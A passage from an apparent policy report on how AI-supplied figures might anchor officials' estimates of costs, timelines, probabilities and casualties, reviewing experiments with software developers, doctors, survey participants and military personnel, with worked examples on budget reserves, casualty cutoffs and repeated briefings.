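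It would also have to start a new record whenever it changed the AI system, which might happen several times before a single bridge opened. Running the new system on old projects would provide a record sooner, but the system's training data may include the final costs of those projects. Its errors on them would then be smaller than its errors on new projects, and the panel would give it too much weight.

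## Costs, timelines, probabilities and casualties in public decisions

A ministry can check its cost estimate for a bridge only after the bridge is built, and a government that puts the chance of a war at 10 percent may never find out whether that estimate was right. Few anchoring experiments have tested the people who produce such figures. The field evidence comes mostly from courts and one admissions office, and the closest test of civil servants is the experiment in which British public managers set deadlines and rated staff. For most numbers in a government briefing, the best evidence comes from other professions, and an AI system rarely supplied the anchor in those studies.

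### Software projects

Much of the evidence on costs and timelines comes from software developers, who estimate jobs in working hours. Wages make up much of the cost of software, so these are close to cost estimates. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes Erik Løhre's doctoral experiments with 381 professional developers. Developers given no figure estimated that a searchable online library would take about 60 hours, while those who first considered whether it would take less than ten hours estimated about 30. For a web application that displayed information on maps, developers given no figure estimated 40 hours on average, while those who first judged how likely the job was to take less than 1,000 hours estimated 160.

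The low number moved estimates by 30 of a possible 50 hours, a ratio of 0.6, and the high number moved them by 120 of a possible 960, a ratio of about 0.13. Despite its lower ratio, the high number quadrupled the estimate, while the low number halved it. The comparison is rough because the projects differed. Løhre thought the developers who said 60 hours were probably closer to the truth, but that is his judgment, not a measured result.

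Long service seems to reduce anchoring a little. Løhre and Jørgensen (2016), in *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, found that anchors shifted the estimates of developers with longer tenure less. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, found that the effect was still significant among the most experienced.

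In the study closest to public procurement, a field experiment, Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Aranda (2011) reviews it in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. Lorko and colleagues describe the experiment's anchoring effects as relatively small. They suggest that the companies took more care because the researchers had told them that accurate estimates might bring more work. That would fit the view that professional settings weaken anchoring, although randomly assigned incentives have made little difference in the laboratory. The companies may also have had more information to weigh against the anchor.

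A question can introduce an anchor without suggesting an answer. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked software professionals about the same work in two ways. Those asked how much they could complete in a fixed number of hours gave much lower effort estimates than those asked how many hours the work required. A minister who asks what a department can finish before the election is using the first format.

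Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen also found a large anchoring effect when 410 developers estimated their own productivity, and a workshop on biases reduced it.

None of these numbers came from an AI system. The developers also had an advantage over most public planners, because a software company that keeps records can compare its estimates with the actual hours within months. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost 102 million dollars, against an original budget of 7 million.

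### One number and three rounds of estimates

Planners often estimate similar jobs repeatedly, so it matters whether an anchor wears off. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) tested this in a later version of *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, with 93 participants, mostly students. Participants judged statements comparing pairs of two-digit numbers until they had given 400 correct answers. Before the first round, one group considered whether this would take more or less than 3 minutes, a second group considered 20 minutes, and a third saw no number. Everyone then estimated the time and did the task in each of three rounds. The laboratory had no clocks, and nobody learned how long a round had taken.

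The table gives average times in seconds.

| Round | Estimate after 3 minutes | Estimate with no number | Estimate after 20 minutes | Actual time, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393 | 577 | 868 | 763 |
| 2 | 472 | 634 | 809 | 658 |
| 3 | 520 | 608 | 775 | 636 |

The two anchored groups still differed significantly in the third round, even though they had seen the anchor only once and could earn up to 4.50 Australian dollars a round for an accurate estimate. Lorko and colleagues conclude that the effect diminished only slightly, but their averages suggest a larger decline. The gap between the groups fell from 475 seconds to 255, and the anchoring index, calculated from averages, fell from 0.47 to 0.25.

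The high anchor reduced the average error at first. In the first round, people who saw no number underestimated how long the task would take by 164 seconds on average, while those who saw 20 minutes overestimated it by 77 seconds. By the third round, the group without a number was almost exactly right on average, and the high-anchor group was 115 seconds too high. A pessimistic AI estimate might similarly correct a ministry's optimism for some years, then inflate its budgets once officials were no longer optimistic.

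After the last round, participants estimated how long they had just taken. Their answers again differed according to the number they had seen at the start, although the groups had worked at about the same speed. Planners who rely on their memory of past projects may therefore carry an old anchor into the next estimate. Records are safer, and in this experiment the average duration of completed tasks was a better predictor than the participants' own estimates.

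No group received feedback, so the experiment does not show whether feedback would have removed the effect. The task also took ten minutes, so the results may not apply to a ten-year construction project. Engineers can price a bridge's thousands of parts separately, which may give them a protection against the effect that the students lacked.

### Probabilities

Of the four quantities, probabilities have the most direct evidence on AI-supplied estimates. General practitioners and radiologists have both estimated probabilities while seeing an AI system's estimate. The national security professionals, some of whom thought their advice came from an algorithm, if anything adjusted their estimates too little in response to that advice.

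The best-known evidence on a probability that matters to governments is a survey Plous published in 1989, in which numbers such as 1 and 90 percent moved estimates of the chance of nuclear war. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, he adds that it made no significant difference whether people estimated the chance that war would happen or the chance that it would not. He also argues that an analyst who has just worked out a worst case, such as the largest stockpile an adversary might have, will find it hard to give an accurate assessment afterwards, though the survey did not test this.

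Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of nuclear war soon enough for the result to be useful. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. Suppose one analyst puts the chance at 1 percent a year and another, influenced by a model's figure, puts it at 2 percent. The chance of forty years without a war is 67 percent if the first analyst is right and 45 percent if the second is. After forty years without a war, someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would favour the first by only 60 to 40.

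Irrelevant numbers shifted doctors' estimates in an experiment, even though doctors can check a diagnosis relatively soon. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, sent family physicians in Iowa a case of possible pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. Some of the 191 respondents were first asked whether the chance of an embolism was above or below 1 percent, and the others whether it was above or below 90 percent. Their own estimates then averaged 23 percent after the low number and 53 percent after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.34. In a separate experiment, people with HIV estimated the chance that a partner had caught the virus after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43 and 64 percent after the same two numbers.

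Brewer and colleagues told some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and asked them to justify their answers in writing. This did not reduce anchoring. These doctors' estimates averaged 21 percent after the low anchor and 54 percent after the high one, compared with 24 and 53 percent for the others. Only about half as many doctors replied when they expected a review, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a budget committee's questions will keep an engineer from anchoring on an AI estimate.

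The doctors' treatment plans, however, were no more aggressive after the high number than after the low one. Most chose to order tests, which may have seemed sensible at either 23 or 53 percent. Brewer and colleagues favour a more complicated explanation, in which the number changed the doctors' beliefs but also distorted their sense of the scale, and the two effects cancelled out in their choices. Among doctors who gave the same probability, those who had seen the low number chose somewhat more aggressive treatment. Scale distortion would explain this, because 30 percent may feel high to someone who has just considered 1 percent. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that worried doctors might both give higher probabilities and treat more aggressively, which could produce the same pattern.

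If the scale explanation is right, an anchor does less harm when the same person makes the estimate and the decision. In government, one person usually makes the estimate and another makes the decision. An analyst may write "53 percent" without being more alarmed than if she had written "23 percent", but the minister who reads it sees only the number. Brewer and colleagues raise the same concern about a doctor who passes an anchored estimate on to a patient, although they did not test it.

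### How sure people are

A government often needs to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one, because it must decide how much money to hold in reserve. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested whether anchors affect that range. They asked 732 Americans online about the prices of double rooms in four-star hotels in central Rome on one Saturday. Some participants estimated the average price. Others drew a chart showing what share of the prices they thought fell into each 50-dollar band. Except in a control group, participants first said whether the average was above or below an anchor of either 134 or 546 dollars.

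The table summarises the charts. Skew describes their shape, and a positive value means a longer tail of high prices.

| Number seen first | Average price | Standard deviation | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 363 | 151 | 0.36 |
| 134 | 339 | 141 | 0.48 |
| 546 | 418 | 134 | 0.05 |

Both numbers made people's charts narrower, as if they had become surer of the prices. The high number also removed most of the tail of high prices. The low number changed the charts' shape only slightly, and that change could have been chance.

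Suppose an engineer's uncertainty about the cost of a bridge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 million. A reserve of 128 million above her average estimate would be enough nine times in ten. If an AI estimate narrowed her uncertainty by 11 percent, as the high number did for hotel prices, she would ask for about 114 million. The smaller reserve is right if the AI estimate gave her real information about the cost. The hotel figures came without any explanation, so the participants had much less reason to become more certain.

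Drawing a chart also weakened the anchoring effect on the average. People who gave a single figure averaged 292 dollars after the low number and 481 after the high one, a gap of 189 dollars, compared with 80 for people who drew charts. This supports asking experts for a full range before they settle on one figure, although the participants were members of the public and the question was about hotels.

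### Casualties

No published experiment appears to have asked officers, intelligence analysts or emergency planners to estimate deaths after seeing an AI system's figure. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* sketches a system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage.

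The experiments closest to this topic tested whether soldiers would approve strikes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The difference was largest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

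Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study. The soldiers trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers, but this comparison cannot show whether they trusted the AI too little or trusted both sources too much. The study also did not measure how far a casualty figure would move a soldier's own estimate.

Two experiments with officer cadets are less directly relevant because neither involved a numerical judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice, and let them answer again. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time after receiving advice, compared with 23 percent for a civilian sample of similar age and education. They responded more to advice from a well-tested source than from one still in training,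 but whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues attribute the cadets' lower rate of switching to military education, but the cadets also had less reason to switch because they were much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly compared with 52 percent for the civilians.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Labels styled as AI output, some of them wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes. An officer estimating how many people are inside a building can't see them, so can't check an AI's estimate by eye as the cadets seem to have done with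 the labels.

Research on public opinion presents casualty figures as part of a scenario. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports fourteen online surveys on support for using nuclear weapons, which varied the projected troop losses from continuing a ground war. Such surveys can show what people would do if they accepted a figure, which is different from how far the figure would shift their own estimates.

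Lawyers, valuers, doctors and developers all moved toward numbers they were shown when estimating other quantities in their own fields. An officer without a firm basis for her own casualty estimate would therefore probably move toward an AI's, and probably further if the target was unlike any she had assessed before. Nobody knows how far she would move or whether that would be a mistake, but the Israeli results suggest that she might resist the AI most when many lives were at stake.

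Even modest anchoring could matter because armed forces sometimes use a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, an expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior officer. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) argues that AI systems may worsen the risks of relying on such numbers. Suppose the cutoff is 10, and an officer who would have estimated 14 deaths sees an AI estimate of 4 and settles halfway, at 9. The strike no longer goes to the senior officer, who would have been the person most likely to question the lower estimate.

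### Feedback, open-ended scales and repetition

Several features of government work could make the pull stronger than it is in experiments, but the evidence for each is thin.

The first is missing feedback. Lorko and colleagues cite an experiment in which traders' prices for baseball cards converged by the third period of a market, and another in which people's prices for listening to unpleasant sounds stayed apart through repeated rounds. Neither price has a true value, so these results are weak evidence about estimates of costs or deaths. Still, it is reasonable to infer that anchors last longer where nobody learns the true value. The students' estimates drifted back over three rounds in one session, but a ministry may build only one large bridge in a decade. Casualty forecasts are also hard to check because they can change the outcome. If a forecast of 5,000 flood deaths prompts an evacuation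 and 50 people die, the death toll doesn't show whether the forecast was good.

Costs, delays and deaths have no natural upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. In the project duration experiment, Lorko and colleagues compared groups that saw a high or low number with a group that saw none. In the third round, only the high number still had a detectable effect. They suggest one possible reason is that estimates cannot fall below zero seconds but can be too high by any amount. They also note that the low number was further from the true duration, which could explain the difference equally well.

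If high numbers can mislead experts more than low ones, one misled person can distort a group's average. Suppose four emergency planners expect 200 deaths, and a fifth, influenced by an AI estimate of 10,000, expects 5,000. Their average is 1,160, but their median is still 200. Using the median limits the effect of an error such as a misplaced zero, but it would also discount a high estimate from a planner who had noticed a failing dam.

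The effect of repetition has the least evidence. The students saw their number once, and none of these experiments tested the effect of repeating a figure across briefings. Repetition might sustain an anchoring effect that would otherwise fade. A careful reader could also mistake the repeated figures for separate estimates.

In an earlier example, an engineer estimated 400 million, with a typical error of 150 million. An AI system with a typical error of 100 million estimated 700 million, and the engineer was right to move to 608 million. Suppose an official starts with the same estimate and typical error as the engineer, but the AI's figure reaches her in a consultant's report, a treasury memo and a regulator's letter, none of which mentions the AI. If she treats them as three independent estimates, each with a typical error of 100 million, she will give them a combined weight of 0.87 and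 settle on 661 million. The extra 53 million comes entirely from her not knowing that the three documents share a source.
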